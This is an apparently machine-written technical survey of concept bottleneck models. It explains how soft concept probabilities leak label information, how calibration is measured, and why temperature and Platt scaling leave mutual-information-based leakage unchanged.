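# Calibrating concept probabilities in concept bottleneck models, and its effect on concept leakage

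## Concept bottleneck models, soft concepts and leakage

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier, usually a neural network, that works in two steps. Its concept predictor maps an input, such as a photograph, to a score for each concept in a list that people fixed in advance. Its label predictor then maps those scores to the final label without other access to the input. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* but traced the idea to recognition systems from 2009. They built one CBM that grades arthritis from knee x-rays using ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and another that identifies a bird's species out of 200 using 112 attributes, such as wing colour.

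*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) illustrates the two steps with a small animal classifier. For one picture, the concept predictor outputs 0.9 for "carnivore", 0.9 for "two-legged" and 0.8 for "claws". From these numbers, the label predictor gives a 90% probability of T. rex and a 10% probability of cat. The "two-legged" prediction is wrong, and when a user corrects it to 0, the label predictor's output switches to cat.

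The 0.9 in this example is a soft concept, meaning that the model passes the concept on as a probability between 0 and 1. A hard concept is either 0 or 1. A designer can produce hard concepts by cutting the probabilities at a threshold, as Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024) do in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*. Havasi and colleagues instead draw many sets of zeros and ones from the predicted probabilities and average the resulting label predictions. Some models, including some of Koh and colleagues' bird classifiers, pass the label predictor a logit, which is the concept predictor's raw output before a sigmoid function converts it to a probability. The logit equals the log-odds of that probability, log(p/(1−p)). Since each can be computed from the other, they carry the same information, and what follows about soft concepts applies to both.

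### Three ways to train the model

The input is x, its true concepts are c, and its true label is y. The concept predictor is g and the label predictor is f, so the model outputs f(g(x)). The loss Lc grows as the predicted concepts depart from the true ones, and Ly is the corresponding loss for the label. Koh and colleagues compared three training regimes.

| Training | What it minimises, summed over the training data | Inputs to the label predictor during training |
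|---|---|---|
| Independent | Lc(g(x), c) for g; separately, Ly(f(c), y) for f | True concepts |
| Sequential | Lc(g(x), c) for g; then, with g fixed, Ly(f(g(x)), y) for f | Predicted concepts |
| Joint | Ly(f(g(x)), y) + λ · Lc(g(x), c), for f and g together | Predicted concepts, which shift as training goes on |

The weight λ sets how heavily joint training penalizes concept errors relative to label errors. As λ approaches 0, joint training becomes ordinary end-to-end training, in which the middle layer isn't trained to predict the concepts, and as λ grows without limit, joint training approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues picked the value with the best label accuracy among those that kept concept accuracy high, which gave λ = 1 for the x-rays and λ = 0.01 for the birds.

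Only sequential and joint training let the label predictor learn from predicted probabilities. An independently trained label predictor may still receive probabilities at test time, but it is trained only on zeros and ones, so it cannot learn to use patterns in the probabilities. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) gives this mismatch between training and use as a reason why independent models tend to predict labels less well. In the bird experiment of Koh and colleagues, the independent and sequential models both misclassified about 24% of the test birds, the joint model 19.9%, and an ordinary network without concepts 17.5%. Koh and colleagues attribute the joint model's advantage to its freedom to modify the concepts to improve label prediction, but that freedom also allows leakage.

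### Interventions

An intervention replaces a predicted concept with its true value at test time. This is useful in medicine, for example, where a radiologist who notices that a predicted bone spur is an artefact of the image can correct that one concept and get a new grade without overruling the whole model. She can also check what the grade would have been if the joint space had been normal. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) adds that an expert can give the model a hint by supplying a concept from their shared vocabulary, when conveying the same information by editing pixels would be impractical.

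Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections with the recorded true concepts. On the x-rays, which are graded from 0 to 3, replacing two of the ten predicted concepts cut the root-mean-square error of the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten replaced, the independent model did best, which fits its training on true concepts.

Evidence that interventions help real users is mixed. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies with a total of 705 participants, some of whom could change the model's concepts. Those participants classified sparrows correctly in 88% of the trials in which they intervened and 79% of those in which they did not. For fraudulent emails, where concepts such as "time pressure" are partly subjective, the figures were 82% and 83%. About a third of the people who could intervene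 never did. Participants chose when to intervene, so the difference for sparrows may partly reflect who intervened and on which pictures. The CBMs in both studies also had independently trained label predictors, so users did not face the difficulty shown in the next example.

### The cat-and-dog example

Havasi and colleagues give the example of an animal classifier with the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the true concepts cannot distinguish them. Under joint training, however, the concept predictor can learn to give "fur" a slightly higher probability than "tail" for pictures of cats, and a slightly lower one for pictures of dogs. The label predictor can then identify the animal by comparing the two probabilities. This is an example of leakage, in which a predicted concept carries information about the label or other concepts beyond what its true value carries.

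A made-up example shows why joint training rewards such a code. Suppose the concept predictor at first gives both concepts a probability of 0.95 for every cat and dog, and the two animals are equally common. The log-likelihood of a prediction is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth, so values nearer to zero are better. Both concepts are in fact present, so their combined log-likelihood is 2 · ln 0.95, or −0.1026. The label predictor can only guess between the animals, so its log-likelihood is ln 0.5, or −0.693.

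Now suppose the concept predictor outputs 0.96 for "fur" and 0.94 for "tail" on cats, and the reverse on dogs. The concept log-likelihood falls by only about 0.0001, to ln 0.96 + ln 0.94. The label log-likelihood can rise by nearly 0.69, almost to zero, if the label predictor puts a large enough weight on the difference between the two scores. λ would have to exceed 6,000 before this change stopped improving the training objective. The concept log-likelihood falls so little because the two shifts nearly cancel. Raising one probability by δ and lowering the other by δ, from a common starting value p, reduces it by only about (δ/p)². Even if both probabilities had already reached 1, lowering one of them to 0.99 would reduce it by just 0.01.

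Interventions break this arrangement. Suppose the model gives a dog 0.94 for "fur" and 0.96 for "tail". A user correctly confirms that the dog has fur, which sets that entry to 1. "Fur" now exceeds "tail", which is the pattern for a cat, so the label predictor switches from the right label to the wrong one. If the user then confirms the tail as well, both entries are 1 and the label predictor again cannot distinguish dogs from cats.

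The damage appears in trained models too. On the bird photographs, Havasi and colleagues found that a joint model with λ = 0.01 classified the species correctly for 82.1% of test images but predicted all 112 concepts correctly for only 0.1%. A hard CBM scored 79.5% and 68.0%. Requiring every concept to be right is a severe test, but the contrast is hard to explain unless the scores carried information besides the concepts. When Havasi and colleagues then fed in true concepts, the soft sequential and joint models got worse, while the hard and the soft independent ones improved. Koh and colleagues had found a milder effect. Interventions helped their sequential models, though less than the independent ones, and raised the error only slightly in a joint x-ray model that they had deliberately trained with too small a λ. So leakage does not ruin every intervention, and the amount of harm depends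 on how the model is trained.

### Two kinds of leakage

This idea can be quantified with mutual information, the amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero when the two are independent, and is usually measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. If there are equally many cats and dogs, there is one bit of uncertainty about the label. The true value of "fur" doesn't reduce this uncertainty, since every animal has fur, but the soft value in the numerical example removes it entirely, since it is always 0.96 for a cat and 0.94 for a dog.

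Ragkousis and Parbhoo define leakage as I(y; ĉ | c), the mutual information between the label y and the soft concepts ĉ once the true concepts c are known. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) instead define leakage for individual concepts and distinguish two kinds. A concept leaks about the label when its predicted value has more mutual information with the label than its true value does. It leaks about another concept when its predicted value has more mutual information with that concept than the true values of the two have with each other. Both definitions subtract the mutual information already present between the true values. For example, fur and scales almost never occur together in nature, so a "fur" score isn't leaking just because it carries some information about scales.

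The two approaches can give different results. If overall confidence varied a good deal from picture to picture, neither the "fur" score nor the "tail" score would identify the animal alone, but the difference between them would. Checking each concept separately would then find little leakage, whereas Ragkousis and Parbhoo's definition, which uses all the scores together, would count the full bit of information.

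Parisini and colleagues show both kinds of leakage in a synthetic task with two binary concepts, where the label is 1 if at least one concept is present. In a hard CBM, the scores for the first concept cluster near 0 and 1, apart from some uncertain cases near 0.5. In a soft joint model with λ = 1, these scores begin to separate by the other concept and by the label too. At λ = 0.01, their distribution looks more like that of the label than that of the first concept.

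### The first evidence

Two papers from 2021 established the problem. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) returned to the knee x-rays and trained joint models with a single concept each. For comparison, a label predictor given the true value of that concept had an error of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint models, which used only a predicted version of the same concept, had errors of 0.44 to 0.50. Because their errors were consistently lower, the predicted concepts almost certainly contained information beyond the concepts themselves.

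Margeloiu and colleagues attributed leakage to joint training, and judged that the sequential and independent models performed similarly to the true concept. Their figures leave some doubt about the sequential model, which had a lower error than the true concept for nine of the ten concepts. But the independent model also had a lower error for six, so the true concept's error was not a strict lower bound, and the comparison cannot settle whether the sequential model leaked.

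Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) ran a cleaner test a month later in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They took images of handwritten digits, removed every four and five, and trained a concept predictor on just two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". Both concepts were false for every remaining image, so their true values gave no information about whether a digit was odd or even. They then froze the concept predictor and trained a label predictor on its probabilities to tell odd from even. The label predictor was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

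Here the concept predictor was trained without task labels, so it had no incentive to encode label information in its scores. Mahinpei and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. The probability of "is a four" depends on how far an image lies from the classifier's boundary around fours, and a nine may well lie closer to that boundary than a zero. Soft scores therefore indicate roughly where each image lies relative to the others, and a flexible label predictor can use that information. Mahinpei and colleagues found the same effect with meaningless concepts defined by random cuts through the input space, and it grew with the number of cuts. They also warned that a moderate number of random hard concepts can capture more about the data than one would expect, so hard concepts do not fully prevent leakage.

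This result shows that concept probabilities can contain information about the label even when the two training steps are separate. Sequential training removes the incentive to encode the label in the probabilities, but it doesn't remove label information they contain incidentally.

Later work has mostly confirmed the diagnosis. On a synthetic data set whose concepts carry no information about the label, *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports high accuracy with soft concepts and accuracy near 0.5 with hard ones. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) conclude more generally that a component can predict a concept well and still encode other information. Sinha and Zhang's *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) puts leakage first among the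 five main limitations of models that learn from annotated concepts.

### Incomplete concept sets

Leakage helps prediction most when the concept set is incomplete, meaning that it lacks some of the information in the input needed to predict the label. Havasi and colleagues write completeness as I(y; x | c) = 0, which means that once the true concepts c are known, the input x provides no further information about the label y.

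In a medical example from Parisini and colleagues, a model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts describes. If the biopsy image contains a trace of the spread, training can encode that trace in the score for tumour grade, because information from the image can reach the label predictor only through the concept scores. A doctor who then corrects the grade also changes the hidden signal about the spread, and the recommendation changes for reasons unrelated to grade.

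Mahinpei and colleagues measured the effect in a toy problem with three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the label is 1 if at least two are true. They gave a joint model only two of the three. The true values of those two determine the label when they agree but not when they differ, which happens half the time. When a label predictor has only those values, its AUC (the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) cannot exceed 0.875, which is the value they observed. The joint model with soft concepts reached 0.999, having recovered the missing concept almost completely. Each of its two scores predicted that concept with an AUC of about 0.75, whereas a score without leakage would give 0.5.

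A complete set of concepts weakens the incentive for leakage but does not remove it. When Mahinpei and colleagues supplied all three concepts, each score still predicted the others with an AUC above 0.6. Havasi and colleagues ran their main comparisons on bird and hospital data that were complete by their measure, and the soft models still leaked. They attribute this to concept predictors that treat each concept separately and so cannot represent that, for example, fur and scales exclude each other. Espinosa Zarlenga regards incomplete sets as normal in practice, because annotation is expensive and nobody can list every relevant concept beforehand. He concludes that some leakage is worth having.

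### Calibration

All of this relies on the exact values of the probabilities, which are often wrong. A concept predictor is calibrated if, among the inputs to which it gives probability p for a concept, a fraction p have the concept. If 200 photographs receive 0.8 for "fur" and 160 of them show an animal with fur, the predictor is calibrated at that value. If only 120 do, it is overconfident, and the calibrated probability would be 0.6. Post-hoc calibration corrects such errors after training by fitting a map from raw scores to probabilities on held-out data.

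There is good reason to hope that calibration would also reduce leakage, because in both earlier examples the leaked information consisted entirely of miscalibration. In a data set of only cats and dogs, every animal has fur and a tail, so the calibrated value of both concepts is 1 for every picture. The 0.96 and the 0.94 were both wrong, and correcting them erases the code. Likewise, in the data set of digits without fours and fives, the calibrated probability of "is a four" is 0 for every picture.

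But they are special cases, because the true concepts never vary. Real concepts are present in some inputs and absent in others, and the input often leaves their presence uncertain, so accurate probabilities vary too. Ragkousis and Parbhoo calibrate their concept probabilities before fitting the part of the label predictor that uses them, arguing that its rules then rest on the true probabilities of the concepts. They still check the calibrated values for leakage. Would calibration reduce the leaked information that the label predictor can exploit, or would it give the predictor the same information on a more accurate scale?

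## How well calibrated concept predictions are

How much difference calibration can make depends on how miscalibrated the concept probabilities are to begin with. Few papers on CBMs measure this, and two of them report values that differ by more than a factor of ten on the same bird photographs.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

In a reliability diagram for a concept, test images are grouped into bins by predicted probability. Each point shows the share of a bin's images that have the concept, plotted against the bin's mean prediction. For a calibrated predictor, the points lie on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means that the concept is present less often than predicted.

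Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. Suppose there are N images, bin m holds n_m of them, their mean predicted probability is p_m, and a fraction a_m of them have the concept. Then

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) · |a_m − p_m|

Here is an invented example with 1,000 photographs and the concept "fur".

| Predicted probability | Photographs | Mean prediction | Share with fur | Gap | Gap × share of photographs |
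|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 400 | 0.10 | 0.15 | +0.05 | +0.020 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 100 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 100 | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.10 | −0.010 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 400 | 0.95 | 0.85 | −0.10 | −0.040 |

The absolute values in the last column add up to an ECE of 0.070, so the predictions are off by seven percentage points on average. The signed values add up to −0.030, which is the overall share of animals with fur (0.49) minus the average prediction (0.52). *Uncertainty Quantification for Motor Imagery BCI* (2025), a study of classifiers for brain signals, reports this signed version alongside ECE because ECE alone does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

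A predictor can have a low ECE without being useful. One that gave all 1,000 photographs a probability of 0.49 would have an ECE of zero, but its output would not help identify which animals have fur.

### The Brier score

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability p and the true value c, which is 0 or 1. It penalizes both miscalibration and uninformative predictions, and a little algebra separates the two. Let π(p) be the fraction of images that have the concept among those with prediction p. Then

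Brier score = mean of (p − π(p))² + mean of π(p) · (1 − π(p))

The first term is the calibration error. The second, known as refinement, is the uncertainty left among images with the same score. It is small when the scores separate images with the concept from images without it. The formula comes from writing p − c as (p − π(p)) + (π(p) − c), squaring it, and averaging over images. The cross term averages to zero because c averages π(p) among images with score p.

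If every photograph in the table received its bin's mean prediction, the calibration term would be 0.006, the refinement term 0.151, and the Brier score 0.157. Replacing the four predictions with 0.15, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.85 would reduce the calibration term to zero but leave the refinement term unchanged, since the same photographs would still share a prediction. Calibration error can therefore be a small part of the Brier score, and an accurate model can get a good Brier score despite poor calibration.

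### Calibration error without bins

ECE depends on the choice of bins. A wide bin can contain overestimates and underestimates that cancel, and narrow bins hold too few images. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, therefore use the empirical cumulative calibration error (ECCE), a measure that Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues described in 2022. Sort the n images from the lowest predicted probability to the highest, and let S_j be the prediction for image j and R_j its true value. The cumulative deviation after k images is

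C_k = (1/n) · Σ (R_j − S_j), summed over j = 1 to k

C_k falls wherever the predictions are too high and rises wherever they are too low. If the predictor is calibrated, C_k stays near zero apart from noise. ECCE-MAD is the largest distance of C_k from zero, and ECCE-R is the distance between its highest and lowest points.

In the fur example, C_k, measured at the end of each bin, rises to 0.020, stays there, falls to 0.010 and ends at −0.030, so ECCE-R is 0.050 and ECCE-MAD is 0.030. Both are below the ECE of 0.070 because errors in opposite directions partly offset each other. If all the errors were in the same direction, all three measures would equal the gap between the average prediction and the overall share of images with the concept.

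### Pooled concepts and rare concepts

Pooling a CBM's predictions across concepts before computing ECE can hide errors in individual concepts. Suppose a model gives "fur" a probability of 0.7 in 100 photographs and "claws" a probability of 0.7 in another 100. Fur is present in 90 of the first set and claws in 50 of the second. Together, the concepts are present in 140 of 200 cases, which matches the predicted 70%, so the pooled ECE is zero. Computed separately, the ECE is 0.2 for each concept. With the same bins and equally many images per concept, the pooled ECE cannot exceed the average of the separate ones. The separate errors are the relevant ones because a label predictor receives each concept as a separate input.

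Rare concepts make the separate errors hard to estimate. If a concept appears in 1% of images, a predictor that always outputs 0 has an ECE of only 0.01, although it never finds the concept. The bins with high probabilities may also hold only a few images. If a bin holds ten images for which 0.8 is the correct probability, the observed share will differ from 0.8 by about 0.10 on average, by chance alone. Because ECE uses absolute values, these chance errors add up instead of cancelling, so ECE estimated from few images tends to be too high.

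One remedy is to choose bins that hold equal numbers of images, but this has its own problems. *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) compared calibration measures on 117,702 image classifiers. Most measures ranked the classifiers similarly to ECE. The version that scores each class separately with equally filled bins agreed less well, and on a reduced version of ImageNet it correlated negatively with other widely used measures. Tao and colleagues suspect that some of its bins cover too broad a range of probabilities. Their classifiers choose one class out of many, so the result may not carry over fully to concepts, but scoring each concept separately raises the same difficulty.

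### Why the probabilities go wrong

Overfitting is the best-known cause of poor calibration. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, it can reduce its loss further only by pushing the probabilities towards 0 and 1. It still makes mistakes on new images, but now with near certainty. Tao and colleagues cite a 2017 finding by Guo and colleagues that many deeper and wider networks are poorly calibrated, and a 2021 finding that some newer, larger architectures are better calibrated than convolutional networks. In their own data, a network's calibration on one data set was a poor predictor of its calibration on another. It is therefore risky to assume that a concept predictor is calibrated because the same kind of network was calibrated on other data.

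A designer can also shift the probabilities deliberately. When a concept is rare, a common remedy is to multiply the loss on images that have it by a weight w, so that the network does not simply learn to answer "absent". For images whose true probability is π, the expected loss is then −wπ · log p − (1 − π) · log(1 − p), and the prediction that minimizes it is

p = wπ / (wπ + 1 − π)

Weighting positive examples by w in the concept loss adds log w to the predicted logit. With w = 9, a concept with a true probability of 0.1 is predicted at 0.5, and one at 0.5 is predicted at 0.9, while one at 0.001 only rises to about 0.009. The weights distort uncertain cases most. Debole and colleagues weight the concept loss this way for their supervised CBMs when the data are imbalanced.

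Joint training can also distort the probabilities, because the label loss can outweigh the concept loss. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, tested this on CUB, the bird photograph dataset that Koh and colleagues used. They trained a model that computes each concept score from a 33-by-33-pixel patch, first on the concepts alone and then with a label loss added. Concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%, while a simple classifier's accuracy at predicting species from the concept scores rose from 43% to 55%.

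Saralajew and colleagues did not measure calibration, but if they used a cut-off of 0.5, their jointly trained concept scores must have been miscalibrated. Concept accuracy with joint training was 70.6%. Debole and colleagues put the share of concepts present in CUB at 20%, so always answering "absent" would be right about 80% of the time. A calibrated predictor with a cut-off of 0.5 would do at least as well, because it picks the likelier answer for every group of images with the same score.

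The label loss may not be the only cause, since a version with smaller patches, trained on the concepts alone, reached only 76.2%. The scoring rule in these models is also a likely cause. It applies a sigmoid to a similarity between −1 and 1, which, taken as written, limits every probability to between 0.27 and 0.73. The model with 90.4% concept accuracy could therefore never be more than 73% confident, which makes it badly underconfident.

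### Labels copied from the species

Calibration is also only as meaningful as the labels used to check it. In the original CUB data, one annotator recorded what was visible in each photograph. Koh and colleagues replaced these records with a majority vote within each species, so all photographs of a species have identical concept labels. If most photographs of a species show a red wing, "red wing" is labelled present even in photographs where a branch hides the wing.

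Saralajew and colleagues found that the two sets of labels agree on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. Agreement was only 84% among annotations that the annotators marked as certain, so doubtful annotations explain little of the mismatch. More of it comes from hidden body parts and differences within a species, such as between males and females. The individual records also contain errors, such as descriptions of a bird's body and tail for a photograph that shows only its head.

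Good calibration on the standard version of CUB can mean that a model has learned which concepts are typical of each species, whether or not they are visible in the photograph. A predictor that recognizes every species and outputs that species' majority-vote labels as zeros and ones would have an ECE of zero when scored against those labels. Its ECE would be about 0.18 when scored against the annotations of the individual photographs, because it is always certain and is wrong in 18% of cases.

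Evidence suggests that models learn this shortcut. Saralajew and colleagues checked where in the image each concept score was highest. In a model trained on the majority-vote labels, this point was near the correct body part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts, and the model often predicted body, wing and tail concepts from the head. When the model was trained on the individual annotations, the figures were 59% and 46%. A belly-colour score that depends on the head largely reflects the species, which is the kind of information that leaks.

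The shared labels also make the test set less informative than its size suggests. CUB has about 5,800 test photographs, or 29 per species. A concept present in ten species has about 290 positive examples, but a model that fails to recognize one of those species can get all 29 of its photographs wrong together.

### Published measurements

*Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) reports an early set of calibration figures. Its stochastic CBM models the concept logits with a joint normal distribution, so that correcting one concept also updates related ones. The paper compares two versions of this model with a hard CBM, an autoregressive CBM and a concept embedding model. The autoregressive CBM predicts each concept partly from the earlier ones, and the concept embedding model represents each concept by a vector instead of one number. The table gives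 the ECE of the concept predictions in percentage points, averaged over ten training runs.

| Model | Synthetic data | CUB | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM | 22.38 | 2.44 | 4.93 |
| Concept embedding model | 23.55 | 3.25 | 7.11 |
| Autoregressive CBM | 13.54 | 2.73 | 6.07 |
| Stochastic CBM, same correlations for all inputs | 20.10 | 2.33 | 2.88 |
| Stochastic CBM, correlations vary by input | 15.57 | 1.85 | 2.22 |

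Calibration depends more on the data set than on the model. On CUB, where the concept labels follow the species, every model is calibrated to within about three points. On the synthetic data, where concept accuracy is only about 62%, the calibration errors are large. The hard CBM's Brier score on that data is 0.288, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by predicting 0.5 every time. The refinement part of the score cannot exceed 0.25, so at least 0.038 is calibration error.

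These figures don't clearly show how joint training affects calibration. The autoregressive model is the only one whose label predictor was trained independently. It is the best calibrated on the synthetic data but less well calibrated than the jointly trained hard CBM on CUB and CIFAR-10. It also has a different architecture. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary soft CBM, the type in which leakage through probabilities is the main concern.

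Debole and colleagues give more recent figures, including some for models that learn concepts from vision-language models, which relate images to text. LaBo uses the similarity between an image and a concept's description as the concept score. LF-CBM trains a concept predictor to reproduce such similarities, and VLG-CBM trains one on labels from an object detector that takes text prompts. Debole and colleagues' VH-CBM fits a Gaussian process to 340 images annotated by people. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that interpolates between labelled examples and estimates its own uncertainty. The table gives the ECCE-R of the concept predictions.

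| Data set | Concepts present | Supervised CBM | LaBo | LF-CBM | VLG-CBM | VH-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d (rendered objects) | 14% | 0.38 | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| CelebA (faces) | 22% | 0.32 | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| Derma (skin lesions) | 12% | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| CUB (birds) | 20% | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.02 |

LaBo's errors nearly equal the share of concepts that are absent, which is the error a model would get by giving every concept a probability of 1. The errors probably reflect the scale of LaBo's similarity scores, which were not designed as probabilities, more than how well it detects concepts in the images.

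The supervised CBM's calibration errors are harder to explain. Its ECCE-R, ECCE-MAD and binned error are almost identical on all four data sets, so nearly all its errors go in one direction. Because most concepts are absent, its probabilities must mainly be too high, averaging roughly 0.5. Class weights raise probabilities, but they can hardly be the whole cause, because on Shapes3d the model separates present from absent concepts almost perfectly (AUC 0.99), and weights barely change probabilities that should be close to 0 or 1.

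On CUB, the supervised CBM's error of 0.32 is thirteen times the 0.024 that Vandenhirtz and colleagues found for a hard CBM with the same 112 concepts and network type (ResNet-18). The choice of error measure doesn't explain the difference, since the binned error of Debole and colleagues' model is also 0.32. Pooling is also an unlikely explanation, because errors in the same direction do not cancel. The remaining possible explanations are differences in training and in how the models turn scores into probabilities, which neither paper tests. Quoting either number as typical of CBMs would be a mistake.

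However, good calibration is possible with few labels. VH-CBM's calibration error stays at or below 0.04 throughout. A linear classifier trained with equally few annotated images, using image features from the vision-language model CLIP, had an error of 0.02 on Shapes3d and 0.07 on the skin lesions, but 0.28 on the faces and 0.23 on the birds.

Few papers report such figures. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) observes that researchers usually evaluate uncertainty methods on the final prediction. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) extends the stochastic CBM but judges its concept predictions by AUC. AUC depends only on how the probabilities rank the images, so it can be high even when the probabilities themselves are wrong. The supervised CBM on Shapes3d, for example, has an AUC of 0.99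 and a calibration error of 0.38.

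## Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling are the simplest common methods of post-hoc calibration. Both rescale the concept predictor's logits, and Platt scaling can also shift them. Both map different logits to different values, so any leaked information remains in the scores. But rescaling can make that information harder or easier for a label predictor to use.

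### The two algorithms

Both methods leave the trained concept predictor unchanged and need held-out inputs with known concepts. Temperature scaling fits a single number, the temperature T.

1. Run the concept predictor on the held-out inputs and record each logit z.
2. For a candidate T, compute the probabilities σ(z/T), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the sigmoid function.
3. Choose the positive T that gives the true concepts the highest average log-likelihood.
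4. From then on, replace every logit z with z/T.

A temperature above 1 moves concept probabilities towards 0.5, and a temperature below 1 moves them towards 0 or 1. A designer can fit one temperature for all concepts or a separate one for each.

Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b, for each concept.

1. Record the concept's logits on the held-out inputs.
2. Choose the a and b for which σ(az + b) gives the true concept values the highest average log-likelihood. This is a logistic regression with the logit as its only input.
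3. From then on, replace the logit z with az + b.
4. Repeat for the other concepts.

Temperature scaling is Platt scaling with a = 1/T and b = 0 (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, 2026).

Platt (1999) devised Platt scaling for classifiers whose raw outputs are not probabilities, in *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods*. Temperature scaling may be older, since *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces it to a 1958 paper by Cox, who used it to test whether probabilities were calibrated. Temperature scaling became popular for neural networks after *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that it cut the expected calibration error of a bird species classifier from 9.19% to 1.85%. On a two-class sentiment task, which is closer to predicting a single concept,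 the error fell from 6.63% to 1.84%. Matrix scaling, which amounts to Platt scaling when there are two classes, also reached 1.84%.

### Which errors they can correct

Temperature scaling leaves a probability of 0.5 unchanged, because the logit of 0.5 is 0 and 0/T is 0. It suits a network that is too confident in both directions, but it cannot correct a constant shift, such as the log 9 that a ninefold weight on positive examples adds to the logit. If this shift has raised a true probability of 0.1 to 0.5, no temperature changes the prediction, but Platt scaling with a = 1 and b = −log 9 restores it to 0.1.

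Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, derive the same kind of shift for models trained after some examples of the more common class are removed. They also show that Platt scaling cannot fully correct the shift if its input is the predicted probability instead of the logit, even when the model fits its reduced training data perfectly. Software implementations differ in which input they use, so this is worth checking.

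With the best a and b, Platt scaling also makes the mean probability on the held-out inputs equal the share of those inputs that have the concept. This would help with the supervised CBMs of Debole and colleagues, whose probabilities seemed mostly too high.

Even when the average probability is correct, individual probabilities can still be miscalibrated, because Platt scaling assumes that the true log-odds are a straight-line function of the logit. Li and Sur (2025), in *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*, prove that Platt scaling works for linear classifiers under specific assumptions, including normally distributed inputs. A deep concept predictor may not meet these assumptions, so a designer should still check its reliability diagram after scaling.

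Concepts that are rare or very easy to predict cause a different problem. Mattei and Loureiro show that a simple search will find the best temperature if the model misclassifies at least one held-out input. If it classifies all of them correctly, the log-likelihood keeps improving as T approaches zero, which pushes every probability to 0 or 1. This can easily happen when each concept has its own temperature and only a few held-out images show the concept. They suggest keeping T at or above 1, or adding a mild penalty to the fit. Without either, a soft concept becomes almost hard. Leakage may then fall, but only because the held-out set was too small to contain an error.

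### What stays the same

Which properties of the scores survive depends on whether b is zero and whether the concepts share one map.

| | One temperature for all concepts | A temperature for each concept | A Platt map for each concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of inputs within a concept | Kept | Kept | Kept if a is positive |
| Side of 0.5 on which a prediction falls | Kept | Kept | Kept for all logits only if b = 0 |
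| Ranking between concepts for one input | Kept | Can change | Can change |

The first row holds because dividing logits by a positive number, or multiplying them by a positive number and adding a constant, never changes their order, so a concept's AUC stays the same. A negative a would reverse the order, but the fit only produces a negative a if higher scores go with the concept being absent.

For the second row, σ(az + b) is above 0.5 when z is above −b/a (for positive a). With a = 0.5 and b = −1, the cut-off moves from a logit of 0 to a logit of 2 (a raw probability of 0.88). The prediction for an image with a raw "fur" probability of 0.85 then changes from present to absent. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) fits a Platt map for each concept of its MixCEM model and states that concept accuracy on the validation data stays the same, but this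 is guaranteed only when b is 0.

The third row matters most for leakage. Suppose an image has logits of 2 for "fur" and 1.5 for "tail", which give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.82. If the fitted temperature is 2 for "fur" and 1 for "tail", the probabilities become 0.73 and 0.82, and "tail" now ranks higher. This change is justified because a probability of 0.8 means the same for both concepts once they are calibrated. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) reports that calibration makes the confidences of different models comparable, and the same reasoning applies to concepts. However, a label predictor trained on the old scores may rely on the old ranking.

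### Why no information is lost

Let q = σ(az + b) be the recalibrated probability, with a not equal to 0. The sigmoid is strictly increasing, so each value of q comes from exactly one logit:

z = (log(q/(1 − q)) − b) / a

Since q can be computed from z, it cannot contain more information about the label y than z does. Since z can also be computed from q, it cannot contain more information than q. Their mutual information with the label must therefore be equal:

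I(y; q) = I(y; z)

The argument also holds for several concepts, each with its own a and b, and when the true concepts c are given. So I(y; q | c) = I(y; z | c), and leakage as Ragkousis and Parbhoo define it does not change. The two kinds of leakage that Parisini and colleagues distinguish do not change either, because both compare amounts of mutual information.

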